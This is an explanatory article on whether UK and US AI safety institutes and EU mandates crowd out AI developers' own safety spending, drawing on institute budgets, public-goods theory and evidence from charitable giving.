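# Crowding out of private AI safety effort by government safety institutes and mandates

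## Public and private AI safety work, and what crowding out means

Developers of the most advanced AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, spend some of their own money on making those models safe. They run evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. They pay for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably act as their developers and users intend. They also build safeguards, such as filters that block requests for help with a weapon, and protect their models from theft. A developer's safety effort is the money, staff time and computing power it puts into this work.

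Since 2023, governments have taken on part of the AI safety work that private organizations do. The UK and the US run institutes that test new models, the UK also pays for alignment research, and the European Union has written safety duties into law.

Economists have long worried that when the state starts to supply something private parties already pay for, those parties may pay less. This is called crowding out. If a government spends £100m on testing AI models and developers then cut their own spending on testing by £60m, total spending rises by only £40m. Whether this happens in AI safety is an open question. There appears to be no published estimate, so the arguments on both sides rely on economic theory, on measurements from charity, research subsidies and regulation, and on what developers have visibly done.

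### What governments do and what they spend

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It began in late 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and DSIT (2025) announced the present name in February of that year. The UK government explained its reason for founding the institute in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, arguing that governments need their own technical expertise before they can act responsibly on advanced AI. AISI now has more than 100 technical staff, who test leading models before and after release and do their own research on safeguards, alignment and ways to control a somewhat misaligned system. The institute is also putting more than £15m into grants for outside researchers.

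The best source on the institute's funding is the research budget that DSIT (2025) published in October 2025. DSIT planned £66m for the financial year 2025/26 and £60m for each of the four years after it. The four-year total of £240m is easy to misread as a new grant on top of the annual budget. The drop from £66m to £60m is a small cut in cash terms, though DSIT described the money as enough to maintain current operations. A year later, in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), the government promised the institute an additional £120m. The Chancellor repeated the sum in his October Budget, as Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reported. The Treasury gave no period for the new money. If the institute spent it evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, its annual budget would rise from £60m to £100m.

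The American counterpart is much smaller. The Biden administration founded it as the US AI Safety Institute, the Trump administration turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by November 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), written by members of Congress, puts its fiscal 2026 allocation at $10m. The congressional text provides "up to $10,000,000", according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in Commerce Justice and Science bill*. *NIST Budget Update*, by NIST officials Gates and Szakal (2026), gives a slightly higher figure of $11.0m.

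Several proposals would increase CAISI's budget. Gates and Szakal reported a request for $28.0m in fiscal 2027. The House Appropriations Committee's *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies report* (2026) proposes up to $15m. A bill to give the center a permanent legal basis would provide $20m a year, and its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the center needs closer to $100m, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. In November 2026 the center's budget was still $10m a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The center then had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research.

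The European Union's AI Office, a part of the European Commission, works mostly through law. Its budget would be a poor guide to its influence, because a government can issue a rule cheaply while companies pay most of the cost of complying.

Even for the institutes, a budget is only a rough measure of public safety effort. The British figure leaves out the institute's priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5bn. The American figure probably overstates safety effort. The focus areas that NIST (2026) listed for CAISI in March 2026 included secure deployment, but also the adoption of American AI abroad and the tracking of competition with China. Spending on those last two purposes doesn't overlap with developers' safety work.

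### Public goods and the offset rate

The usual case for public funding of AI safety is that much safety work is a public good, meaning that it benefits everyone at once and people who do not pay for it cannot be excluded. Suppose one developer pays for a method that detects when a model is deceiving its users, and publishes it. Every rival can use the method, and the public benefits because the rivals' models are safer. The developer gets only a fraction of the benefit, so it has reason to spend too little. Not all safety work fits the definition. A filter that keeps a chatbot from embarrassing the company that owns it mainly benefits that company, and a government test whose results only the testers and the developer see is less of a public good than one whose results are published.

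To measure the private response, write G for the public money, P₀ for what developers would spend on safety without the public programme, and P₁ for what they spend with it. The offset rate c is the fall in private spending per pound of public spending:

c = (P₀ − P₁) / G

With the programme, total spending is G + P₁. Without it, total spending would have been P₀. The difference is G − (P₀ − P₁), which is G − cG, so the programme's net addition is

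G(1 − c).

For a programme of £100m the formula gives these results:

| Offset rate c | Change in developers' spending | Net addition |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no crowding out) | none | £100m |
| 0.6 (partial crowding out) | −£60m | £40m |
| 1 (full crowding out) | −£100m | £0 |
| −0.2 (crowding in) | +£20m | £120m |

In the last row, public spending attracts additional private spending, which governments tend to assume will happen. DSIT introduced its 2025 budget with the estimate that each £1 of public research money brings in, on average, £2 of private research money. In the notation above, that is c = −2, and £100m of public spending would produce £300m of research. But the estimate is an average over all kinds of research, so it is weak evidence about a field in which a handful of companies already do the work.

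The offset rate c can exceed 1. If developers dropped £130m of testing because the government had started £100m of it, total spending would fall by £30m. But developers cannot cut more than they would have spent. If they would have spent only £20m on a line of work, the offset rate for a £100m public programme in that line cannot exceed 0.2. There is therefore little risk of crowding out when public money goes where developers would otherwise spend almost nothing.

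Nobody observes P₀, the amount developers would have spent without the public programme. Suppose developers spend £300m on safety this year and £400m next year, after a £100m public programme has begun. If they would have spent £460m next year without it, the programme displaced £60m of private spending, so c is 0.6. The programme then added only £40m to total spending, even though private spending rose by a third. Safety budgets at growing companies will tend to grow with everything else, so a rise in private spending is no evidence against crowding out. A fall does not prove it either, since spending might have fallen anyway.

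Additionality is effort that exists only because of the public programme. Some funders try to select for it. When AISI opened a grant round in March 2025, DSIT (2025) said that priority would go to "innovations that would not be realised without this support". That is a sensible rule, but it applies to one project at a time. Even if a grant pays for a project that nobody else would have funded, a developer may see that the field is better supplied and fund less of its own research. Part of the grant then replaces private spending instead of adding to it.

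### Tests, research money and rules

Governments supply safety effort through tests, research money and rules, and each could displace private effort in a different way. A government can supply some of these without the others. Neither AISI nor CAISI has regulatory powers, and no American developer has a legal duty to act on CAISI's findings, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* pointed out in July 2026.

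Government testing can crowd out private testing by substituting for it. A developer that expects government scientists to test whether its next model helps with cyberattacks can do less of that testing itself. It may also get credibility and legal protection from the government test that it would otherwise have had to earn. Reich worked at the US institute from April 2024 to January 2025. In *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* (2025), he wrote that companies readily agreed to its voluntary testing because outside tests let them claim that someone else had checked their work, and offered some protection if a disaster led to lawsuits. He often worried that people would mistake the institute for a certification agency. If customers and courts did treat a government test as a seal of approval, a developer would have less to gain from broad testing at its own expense. But an outside test can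 also raise private effort by finding faults that the developer then has to fix.

AISI's 2025 grants were for researchers and non-profit organisations, so developers could not use the money to replace their own spending. The grants could displace private safety work only indirectly, if a developer left a problem to publicly funded academics or if public and private projects competed for the same few people. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told Congress that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in private companies, FedScoop reported. When an institute does hire such an expert away from a developer, part of the public spending moves existing expertise rather than adding to it.

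Companies sometimes help fund public programmes. OpenAI and Microsoft have pledged funds to AISI's Alignment Project, an international programme of alignment research, according to Capacity's *UK launches 40m moonshot AI lab to challenge the US and China*. This may be crowding in, but only to the extent that the companies would not otherwise have spent the same sum on alignment research, in their own laboratories or through their own grants. OpenAI and Anthropic are also providing up to £200m in credits for the use of their models to a new British biosecurity laboratory. A credit probably costs the issuing company less than its face value, and the laboratory's task is to detect biological threats, not to make the companies' models safer.

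The formula does not work well for mandates, which are legal requirements to carry out, document or submit to safety work. A mandate costs the state little and the developer a good deal, so G is close to zero and dividing by it gives a meaningless ratio. Comparing developers' total effort with and without the mandate is more useful. A mandate raises the effort of a company that was doing less than the law requires. It can lower the effort of a company that was doing more, if the company comes to see the legal minimum as enough. It can also move staff from research to paperwork while the budget stays the same.

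### Why a fall in private spending is not the same as a fall in safety

The offset rate, c, is measured in pounds, but some safety work achieves more per pound than other work. If a pound of public work yields a units of safety and a pound of the private work it displaces yields b units, a programme of size G changes safety by G(a − bc). It reduces safety only when c is greater than a/b. If public work is 1.5 times as productive as the private work it replaces, every £100m the government spends produces a net gain worth £50m of private effort, even with full crowding out. If public work is half as productive, an offset rate of 0.6 produces a net loss worth £10m of private effort for every £100m spent.

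There is some reason to think that government testing could be better than the company testing it displaces. Reich harshly criticized company red-teaming, the practice of attacking one's own model to find its faults. He said each company made up its own version and posted the result on its website, whereas the institute wanted tests that others could repeat. Reich was comparing company tests with those of his former employer, and company practice may have improved since he spoke in March 2025. More recent evidence weakly supports the same view. Transformer noted that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that AISI found. The documents don't show whether the companies would have found them unaided, given more time or more reason to look.

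Private safety work could also be better than the government work that displaces it. Reich described the US institute's tests as very narrow in range and aimed at a few specific risks. A developer's own evaluators can test a model throughout training, know how it was built, and can ask their colleagues directly to fix a fault. If a company replaced that work with a few weeks of government testing, total spending on testing might stay the same while the chance of catching a problem fell.

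The effect of crowding out also depends on where the freed money goes. Suppose the developer that cuts £60m of testing after the government spends £100m moves £45m into better safeguards and £15m into training a stronger model. The offset rate is 0.6 for testing but 0.15 for safety effort as a whole, so a study that looked only at testing would report heavy crowding out at a company that had hardly reduced its safety effort. The £15m spent on training may also add risk, because a more capable model can do more damage when it fails. The offset rate doesn't measure this added risk. If the company paid the £15m to its shareholders instead, the offset rate would be the same but the risk would be lower.

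## Why standard public-good theory predicts almost complete offset

The standard economic model of voluntary contributions to a public good predicts an offset rate close to 1 when a government starts to fund the same good on a modest scale. If a developer cares only about the total amount of safety work, it doesn't matter to the developer who funds that work, so for each pound the government spends, it can move most of a pound of its own to something else. This is a mathematical result about idealised contributors, and some of its assumptions fit AI developers badly.

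### Three developers and one public good

Suppose three developers each have a budget of 100. Each divides it between its own safety effort, g, and everything else, x, which covers training, products, sales and profit. G now stands for total safety spending from all sources, and T for the part that the government provides. Each developer tries to make this quantity as large as possible:

0.94 ln x + 0.06 ln G

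Because of the natural logarithm, ln, each extra unit of spending is worth a little less than the one before. With these illustrative weights, a developer would spend 6 of its 100 on safety if nobody else spent anything. A developer's own safety spending counts only as part of G, so the developer values a rival's safety spending exactly as much as its own.

One more unit of other spending is worth 0.94/x to the developer, and one more unit of safety spending is worth 0.06/G. It moves money between them until the two values are equal, which happens when x = 15.67G. Since x is 100 − g, the developer's best choice is

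g = 6 − 0.94 × (safety spending by everyone else).

So each unit that somebody else spends lowers the developer's own spending by 0.94. Adding the three budgets together, other spending totals 300 − G, which must equal 3 × 15.67G, or 47G. This gives G = 300/48 = 6.25, so each developer spends about 2.08. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no developer can do better by changing its own spending while the others keep theirs fixed. Total safety spending is barely above the 6 that one developer would spend alone. If the three could sign a binding agreement, they would choose a total of 18.

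If the government provides 3 units of safety work and charges the cost to taxpayers outside the industry, each developer counts those units as spending by somebody else and cuts its own. Private safety spending falls from 6.25 to 3.3125, so G rises only to 6.3125. The offset rate is 2.9375/3, or about 98%. A cash gift of 3 units, shared among the developers, would raise G to the same level, because 303/48 is also 6.3125. The developers treat the public programme as extra income and spend nearly all of it on other things.

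If the government instead taxes each developer 1 unit to pay for the programme, G does not change. Each developer cuts its safety spending by 1, from 2.08 to 1.08, and has as much left for other purposes as before.

The developers can't cut below zero, however. With outside taxpayers paying, private safety spending reaches zero when the government provides about 6.38 units. Beyond that point each further public unit adds a full unit to the total:

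| Public provision T | Private safety spending | Total G | Offset rate over the whole programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.25 | 6.25 | – |
| 3 | 3.31 | 6.31 | 0.98 |
| 6.38 | 0 | 6.38 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0.63 |
| 20 | 0 | 20 | 0.31 |

A programme three times as large as the industry's original effort has a fairly low overall offset rate, even though its first 6 units add almost nothing to total effort.

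### The neutrality theorem

The result doesn't depend on logarithms or on the developers being alike. Warr (1983), in *The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution of Income*, proved it for any number of people with different tastes, each buying many private goods and giving to one public good. His argument has three steps. A person who gives something balances the value of private goods against the value of the public good, so at given prices the amount they spend on private goods depends only on G. That amount must also equal their income minus their gift. Adding these equations across everyone gives

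total income − G = a function of G alone.

Individual incomes have dropped out, so moving income from one contributor to another cannot change G. In the example, if the government takes 1 unit from one developer and gives it to another, the first cuts its safety spending to 1.08, the second raises its own to 3.08, and the total stays at 6.25.

Warr's 1983 proof concerns redistribution, but the same addition covers a public programme. If the developers pay for T through taxes, their combined budget is 300 − T and their combined safety spending is G − T. The equation becomes (300 − T) − (G − T) = 47G, and T cancels, so G does not change. If outsiders pay, the budget stays at 300 and G = (300 + T)/48, so G still rises slightly. Andreoni and Bergstrom (1996), in *Do Government Subsidies Increase the Private Supply of Public Goods?*, credit Warr's 1982 paper with the finding that contributors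 offset a small tax-financed contribution dollar for dollar.

Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the Private Provision of Public Goods*, put the theory into its standard form. They showed that, under weak assumptions, the model has exactly one equilibrium, which rules out the argument that government could push contributors from a bad equilibrium to a better one. They also showed that small redistributions among contributors leave the total unchanged, while larger ones change who contributes and so change the total. Complete crowding out by lump-sum taxes on givers surprised economists at the time, according to Andreoni and Kanbur (2007), in *Twenty Surprising Years of BBV*, but most graduate courses in public economics now teach it.

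Real programmes usually fall between the two ways of paying. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Public Goods* lecture notes give a formula for a single contributor who pays some share of the tax. With the weights used above, the offset rate is 94% if the contributor pays none of the tax, 97% if it pays half and 100% if it pays all. Who pays therefore makes little difference to the offset when the contributor would spend only a small part of any extra income on safety.

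### Why more contributors mean more offset

Let n be the number of contributors and a the share of its resources that each would put into safety if it acted alone. In the example n is 3 and a is 0.06. For a programme that outsiders pay for, and while all the contributors are still giving, the same steps lead to

dG/dT = a / (a + n(1 − a)).

The left side is the rise in total safety spending per unit of public provision, so the offset rate is 1 minus this fraction. In the example, the fraction is 0.06/2.88, or 1/48.

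The number of contributors matters because each of them keeps other spending in a fixed proportion to G. For G to rise by 1 unit, every developer must first be able to afford 15.67 more units of other things. With three developers, that takes 47 units of other spending for each extra unit of safety, so safety gets 1 unit in every 48. With ten developers it gets 1 in about 158. The formula gives these offset rates:

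| Share a spent on safety when acting alone | 1 contributor | 3 contributors | 10 contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 94% | 98% | 99% |
| 0.20 | 80% | 92% | 98% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 75% | 91% |

The prediction depends little on a when there are several contributors. Even developers that would each devote a fifth of their resources to safety would offset more than nine-tenths of the programme.

### Where the result breaks

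The theorem assumes that everyone it covers contributes something. Where developers would spend nothing anyway, government spending adds in full to the total. An average offset rate for the whole industry can hide this, because government spending may be almost fully offset in one type of work and not at all in another.

Neutrality also fails when a tax exceeds what a contributor was giving. Suppose the government taxes each of the three developers 3 units and buys 9 units of safety work. Each had been spending only 2.08, so it cannot recover the whole tax by cutting its safety spending. All three stop, and G rises from 6.25 to 9. The effect is small when the taxes exceed contributions by only a little. If one developer alone pays a tax of 3 units for a programme of 3 units, it stops giving and also cuts other spending, but the other two reduce their contributions enough to offset most of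 the remaining increase, and G rises only to 6.28. Andreoni and Bergstrom argue that the limit on taxes is more than a technicality, since a government would have to collect far more than people give voluntarily to provide the efficient amount of a public good.

Differences in taste do not break the theorem by themselves, as Warr's proof allows for them, but they can push some contributors to zero. The theorem then fails, though the offset can stay high. Suppose one developer gives safety a weight of 0.12 and the other two keep 0.06. The first spends 12 and the other two spend nothing, because each stops contributing once spending by others reaches 6.38. If outsiders then pay for 3 public units, G rises from 12 to 12.36, an offset rate of 88%. If the government taxes each developer 1 unit instead, G still rises to 12.24, because the two that were giving nothing have no safety spending to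 cut.

Offset falls further short of complete when public work does not replace private work. Warr noted that his analysis does not extend directly to two or more public goods. For example, if safety consists of evaluations and alignment research, each with a weight of 0.03, the developers spend 3.125 on each, for the same total of 6.25. If outsiders then pay for 5 units of government evaluations, the developers stop funding evaluations but spend almost the same amount on alignment research, 3.16. Total safety spending rises by 1.91, so the offset rate is 62%. With a single kind of safety work, the same 5 units would have added only 0.10.

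Private giving can offset a government transfer even across separate public goods. *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, a review of this literature by Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2019), describes a result by Cornes and Itaya in which one person gives only to good A, another gives only to good B, and a third gives to both. If the government moves income from the first to the second, the first gives less to A, the second gives more to B, and the third moves money from B to A, leaving both totals unchanged. A developer that funds both evaluations and alignment research can offset government funding in the same way, by moving its own money away from whichever the government favours. It can do this only until its spending on the favoured work reaches zero, as in the example of the 5 units of evaluations.

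The form of public support also matters. Andreoni and Bergstrom modelled a government that pays a fixed share of each contributor's giving and recovers the cost by taxing the same contributors. Suppose the government pays half of each developer's safety spending and taxes the three developers equally to cover the cost. When a developer buys one more unit of safety work, it pays half directly and a third of the other half through its taxes, so the unit costs it 0.67 instead of 1. Total safety spending rises from 6.25 to 9.28. All the money still comes from the developers, and each one's tax of 1.55 is less than it was giving before.

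The same subsidy has no effect if the government fixes the taxes in advance and spends whatever remains on its own safety work. A developer that buys another unit then pays half the price, but the government buys half a unit less, so G rises by only half a unit. Raising G by a full unit therefore costs the developer as much as it did before the subsidy.

### The large-economy critique

Taken literally, the model also makes predictions that are plainly wrong. In *Privately Provided Public Goods in a Large Economy*, Andreoni (1988) showed that the fraction of people who contribute in the model shrinks to zero as the economy grows. He concluded that a model with no other motives for giving has "little, if any, predictive power". In a later paper, he gave National Public Radio and the American Red Cross as examples of what the model cannot explain, since both depend on gifts in large economies.

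If the example had 100 identical developers instead of three, total safety spending would be 6.38, little more than before, and each would contribute about 0.06. If one of them had a budget of 99, it would contribute nothing, because it stops giving when the total reaches 6.32. As the group grows, smaller and smaller differences in budget are enough to make everyone but the richest stop contributing. Bernheim (1986) also found, in *On the Voluntary and Involuntary Provision of Public Goods*, that assuming people care only about the total has "untenable implications".

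Small differences in budget can lead the standard model to predict that most contributors give nothing, even in a group as small as the leading AI developers. If one of three developers has a budget of 107 and the other two have 100, the model predicts that the richest spends 6.42 on safety and the others spend nothing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind differ in resources by much more than 7%, yet all of them test their models and pay for safeguards. Either they are not contributing to a single shared good, or they get something from their own safety work that they would not get from a rival's. Both explanations weaken the case for a 98% offset, which comes from the same assumptions as the prediction that only one developer would contribute.

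Warr's theorem does better in the laboratory. *Income Redistribution and Public Good Provision* reports an experiment in which researchers unexpectedly redistributed income within groups that were paying for a public good. The groups' total contributions did not change, as the theorem predicts, but individuals adjusted their contributions by less than it predicts. This is some evidence that neutrality can hold roughly in small groups, where people can easily see what others have. However, the experiment tested redistribution among players rather than a public programme, and the players did not face the customer and legal pressures that companies do.

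### Which assumptions fit AI developers

The British and American AI safety institutes draw on general public budgets, and AI developers pay only a small part of the taxes that fund them. This resembles the case of outside taxpayers, so the model predicts a very small gain in total safety effort instead of none. The model also assumes that there are few contributors and that each gives safety a modest share of its resources. This seems reasonable, although developers rarely publish what they spend.

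The fixed budget is less realistic, since a leading developer can raise more capital, but dropping that assumption strengthens the prediction. The small gain in the example exists only because developers feel a little richer and spend a little of the difference on safety. A company that can raise unlimited capital at a constant cost would buy safety work until another unit was no longer worth the cost. It would reach the same total with or without the government's contribution, so the offset would be complete as long as the company was still spending on safety. The MIT notes derive the same result for a contributor who values each extra dollar of other spending as much as the last.

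The model also assumes that developers know enough about one another to work out their best response, but a developer can probably only guess at a rival's safety budget. Barbieri and Malueg found that contributors who do not know each other's incomes may cut their giving by exactly what the government adds, by less or by more. *Voluntary Contributions to a Public Good* shows that neutrality also depends on contributors ignoring the effect of their own decisions on the relative prices of private goods. That assumption is doubtful for companies that buy a large part of the world's advanced chips and compete for the same researchers.

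Developers also interact repeatedly, whereas the model has them choose only once. Andreoni and Bergstrom point out that a repeated contribution game has many equilibria, including efficient ones. Each of two rivals might keep up its safety effort because it expects that if it stopped, the other would too. Faias and colleagues describe Sugden's model of reciprocity, in which people feel obliged to match what others contribute. A developer that felt this way about a government institute might respond to public spending by spending more. But the theory gives no reason to expect this in AI, and a company under competitive pressure could just as well take the government's effort as a reason to do less.

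The assumption that fits AI developers worst may be that their other spending is harmless. In the example, the 3 public units free 2.94 units for other uses and raise total safety spending by 0.06. If developers spent the freed money on training more dangerous models and did not allow for the added risk, the programme would reduce safety overall if each freed unit did more harm than 0.021 units of safety work could undo. *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods for Bads* (Kotchen 2007) studies people who give partly to make up for damage they do themselves, such as travellers who pay to offset the carbon from a flight. Its model avoids one of the standard model's worst predictions, that average giving falls to zero in a large economy. It probably better describes a company that creates a risk and pays to reduce it. Even so, a developer that cared only about the remaining risk would have reason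 to spend less once the government had reduced some of it.

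## Private returns to safety, and what charity studies measured

The standard model cannot explain why several developers of very different sizes all pay for safety work. One fix is to assume that each developer gets a private return, which is a benefit from its own safety work that it would not get from anyone else's. For example, a developer that blocks dangerous answers may have fewer incidents, more loyal customers and a better defence in court, but it gets little of this from its rivals' filters. Public safety work is then an imperfect substitute for the developer's own, so the developer has a reason to keep spending after the government steps in.

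Andreoni, who had shown in 1988 how badly the standard model describes large economies, brought this idea into the study of charity. In *Giving with Impure Altruism* (1989), he assumed that people get a "warm glow" from giving in addition to any concern for the cause, and called such givers impurely altruistic. In *Impure altruism and donations to public goods* (1990), he concluded that crowding out is incomplete if people care whether a gift comes from them or from the government. Cornes and Sandler had published a similar model in 1984, in which one purchase produces both a public and a private benefit. Their joint-product model suits companies better because it needs no assumption about feelings. For example, a filter that a developer pays for protects both the public and the developer's sales.

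### How a private return lowers the offset

In the standard model a contributor cares about its other spending, x, and the total supply of the public good, G. Andreoni's model adds the contributor's own gift, g, as a separate source of satisfaction, so the utility function becomes U(x, G, g). The gift counts twice, once as part of G and once by itself. Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2017), in *Why Do People Give?*, work with a convenient form of it:

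(1 − α − β) ln x + α ln G + β ln g

Here α is the weight on the total and β is the weight on the contributor's own gift. If β is zero, this is the standard model again, and α = 0.06 gives the three developers from the earlier example, each with a budget of 100. A developer now moves money into safety until

(1 − α − β)/x = α/G + β/g.

The right side of the equation is the value of one more unit of safety spending, which now has a public part, α/G, and a private part, β/g. Government safety work raises G and shrinks the public part, so the developer cuts its own spending. But government work does not enter g, and the private part grows as the developer cuts, so the developer stops well before its cuts have cancelled out the government's programme.

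The table keeps the sum of the two weights at 0.06 and moves some of the weight from the public part to the private part. In each row, outside taxpayers pay for 3 units of public safety work.

| Weight on the total (α) | Weight on own spending (β) | Private spending without the programme | Private spending with it | Offset rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0 | 6.25 | 3.31 | 98% |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 8.28 | 6.71 | 52% |
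| 0.04 | 0.02 | 10.27 | 9.30 | 32% |
| 0.03 | 0.03 | 12.24 | 11.64 | 20% |
| 0 | 0.06 | 18.00 | 18.00 | 0% |

Moving only a sixth of the weight to the private part cuts the offset almost in half. A private return has such a large effect because a developer's own spending is only a third of the total, so an extra unit makes a bigger proportional difference to g than to G. With n identical developers who each spend a small share of their budget on safety, the offset on the first pound of public money is roughly

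α / (α + nβ).

For the second row of the table, the formula gives 0.05/0.08, or about 63%, and the exact figure is 61%. The formula also reverses one result of the standard model, in which more contributors meant more offset. With ten developers instead of three, the same weights give an offset of about a third on the first pound, because each developer has so little influence on the total that it spends mainly for its own benefit, which the government's programme hardly affects.

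The offset also falls as the programme grows. With the same weights and three developers, it is 52% for a programme of 3 units and 34% for one of 10. A large programme displaces all the private spending that responds to the total, and the rest remains.

These results assume that a private return comes only from one's own contribution. That assumption is safer for donors than for companies, because a government can supply some of a developer's private return but nobody else can supply a donor's warm glow. Suppose the 3 public units are tests of the developers' own models, one unit for each developer, and customers and courts trust these tests as much as the developer's own. With the weights from the second row, the offset then rises from 52% back to 97%. A private return therefore protects private effort only if the developer has to do the work itself to get it.

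### Which safety work is most exposed

No one appears to have measured the private return to any kind of safety work, so a ranking has to rely on reasoning about who benefits. For each kind, it matters how much the developer gains from its own work and whether a government could do that work instead.

| Kind of work | Gain to the developer itself | Can government work replace it? | Exposure to crowding out |
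|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards against embarrassing outputs | High: customers, press, lawsuits | Hardly | Low |
| Security against theft of the model | High: the model is a main asset | Hardly | Low |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Mixed | Largely | High |
| Published alignment theory | Low | Largely | High per pound, but little to displace |

A filter that stops a chatbot from insulting customers is profitable for the company that builds it, and no government is likely to provide one. Protecting a model from theft also benefits the public, since a stolen model could end up with people who remove its safeguards. But theft would also deprive the developer of a very expensive asset, so it would pay for most of this protection without government help. Government advice on security could raise private spending if it showed a company that its defences were weaker than it thought.

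Tests for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can help somebody make a biological weapon, benefit both the public and the developer. Much of the benefit goes to the public, because the victims of an attack need not be customers. The developer learns what to fix and can show regulators and courts that it took care. But a government test can provide much of the same reassurance, and Reich's account of why companies welcomed the US institute's tests suggests that developers value getting it from the government. So although developers benefit from doing their own tests, that may not prevent government tests from crowding them out.

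A developer that publishes alignment theory gives most of the benefit away, though it may gain some credit with researchers it wants to hire. The formula therefore predicts a very high offset on the first pound of public spending. But developers may do very little work that brings them no private return, which leaves little to displace. If the three developers gained nothing private from published theory and together spent only 0.2 units on it, the offset rate for a public programme of 3 units could not exceed 7%. Developers do publish alignment research, so some of them must have a motive beyond immediate profit, or gain more from publishing than this example allows.

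Private effort therefore falls most where developers already spend a good deal, mostly for reasons the government can satisfy for them. Tests for dangerous capabilities fit that description best of anything in the table. The categories are not fixed, though. For example, research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably is alignment research, but it also improves the product, so a developer that keeps the results to itself may earn a high private return.

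Reputation makes the ranking less certain, because customers may judge a developer's safety effort against its rivals'. *On the Crowding-Out Effects of Tax-Financed Charitable Contributions by the Government* examines donors who get their warm glow from comparing their gifts with their peers'. This competition can strengthen or weaken crowding out, depending on the donors' preferences and incomes, so theory alone can't settle how competing for a reputation for safety would affect crowding out among developers.

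### What happened in the laboratory

Economists have measured the offset for charitable giving with experiments and with studies of real donations. In an experiment, the researcher sets the "government" contribution and makes sure all participants know it.

Andreoni (1993), in *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis*, put 108 economics students into groups of three. Each student had seven tokens per round and chose how many to put into a group investment that raised everyone's earnings. In the self-interested equilibrium each student contributed three tokens, but the group earned the most if each contributed six. In some groups, a tax automatically moved two tokens from each student into the investment. The standard model predicts that these students would cut their voluntary contributions by exactly two tokens.

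In Andreoni's experiment, students cut their voluntary contributions by less than they were taxed. Students without the tax contributed 2.78 tokens on average, and students with it contributed 3.35, counting the tax. The 2-token tax therefore raised contributions by 0.57 tokens, because lower voluntary giving offset 71.5% of it. The offset was 84% in the last round of each four-round game, when generosity could no longer influence how the same partners behaved later. To check that the students weren't just reacting to a smaller table of payoffs, Andreoni gave one group the original choices with a compulsory minimum of two tokens, and it also contributed 3.35.

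The students knew only that their contributions would raise other students' earnings, so they had no charitable cause to feel good about supporting. Andreoni suggested that the tax may have made contributing less risky, because each student could be sure that the other two had put in at least two tokens. His experiment is therefore closer to a mandate that binds every developer than to a government institute that works alongside them.

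Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues paired each of 85 students at the University of Pittsburgh with a child whose home had suffered a serious fire. A foundation gave a fixed sum for books for the child, and the student could add to it from an endowment of $40 or $46. Nobody else was buying the child books, so the student knew exactly what the total would be. Each student made six decisions with different sums, and the researchers carried out one of them, chosen at random.

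To measure the offset, the researchers moved $6 from each student's endowment to the foundation's gift, as if a tax had paid for the increase. When the foundation's gift rose from $4 to $10, the students cut their own gifts by 94% of the increase. When it rose from $28 to $34, they cut them by 77%. Some students gave nothing or everything, which distorts these figures, and correcting for this raised them to 97% and 82%. The estimates at the low level, 94% and 97%, are statistically indistinguishable from full crowding out, but those at the high level are not. Impure altruism predicts this fall between the low and high levels, but the evidence for it is moderate (p = 0.07).

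The paper also explains why a single offset rate is not enough to identify a giver's motives. When others give $10, an offset of 80% fits a giver with a weight of 0.27 on the total and 0.01 on the gift itself, but it also fits a giver with a weight of 0.35 on each. It also fits someone who cares nothing about the total and always gives away 80% of their income, because they would give 80 cents less if the government taxed them $1.

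This last case matters for AI because general taxpayers, not developers, pay for the safety institutes. A developer that spent on safety only for its own benefit would not reduce that spending at all. The more relevant comparison in the experiment is between cases where the foundation gave more and the student's own endowment stayed at $40. Students then offset 64% of the increase at the low level and 22 percentage points less at the high level. Even these figures do not carry over directly to developers. The students gave away about a third to two-fifths of each extra dollar they had, so a purely altruistic student would have offset only 60% to 70% of the foundation's increase. The developers in the standard model, who put only 6% of their extra resources into safety, would offset nearly all of it.

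Other laboratory results vary widely. Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues cite an experiment by Eckel, Grossman and Johnston in which the offset was either zero or complete, depending on how the researchers described the tax. *Government support and charitable donations*, a 2017 meta-analysis by de Wit and Bekkers, found that an extra $1 of government support reduced private donations by $0.64 on average in experiments. *Crowding-out or crowding-in*, by de Wit, Bekkers and Wiepking, reports a 95% confidence interval of $0.58 to $0.70 for that estimate.

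### What happened to real donations

De Wit and Bekkers found that an extra $1 of government support was associated with an average rise of $0.06 in private donations in nonexperimental studies, but with an average fall in experiments. Across both kinds of study, about two-thirds of the estimates were negative and a third were positive.

A widely cited early estimate comes from public radio in the United States. Kingma (1989), in *An Accurate Measurement of the Crowd-Out Effect, Income Effect, and Price Effect*, sought to improve on the poor data of earlier work by matching individual households' gifts with the stations' revenue, including government grants. Andreoni put Kingma's estimate at roughly 13%, so $100 of public money displaced about $13 of listeners' gifts. This effect is small and may not be stable. Manzoor and Straub, in *The robustness of Kingma's crowd-out estimate* (2005),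 reproduced Kingma's results with his original data, but the results did not hold up when they applied the same method to very similar data from 1996.

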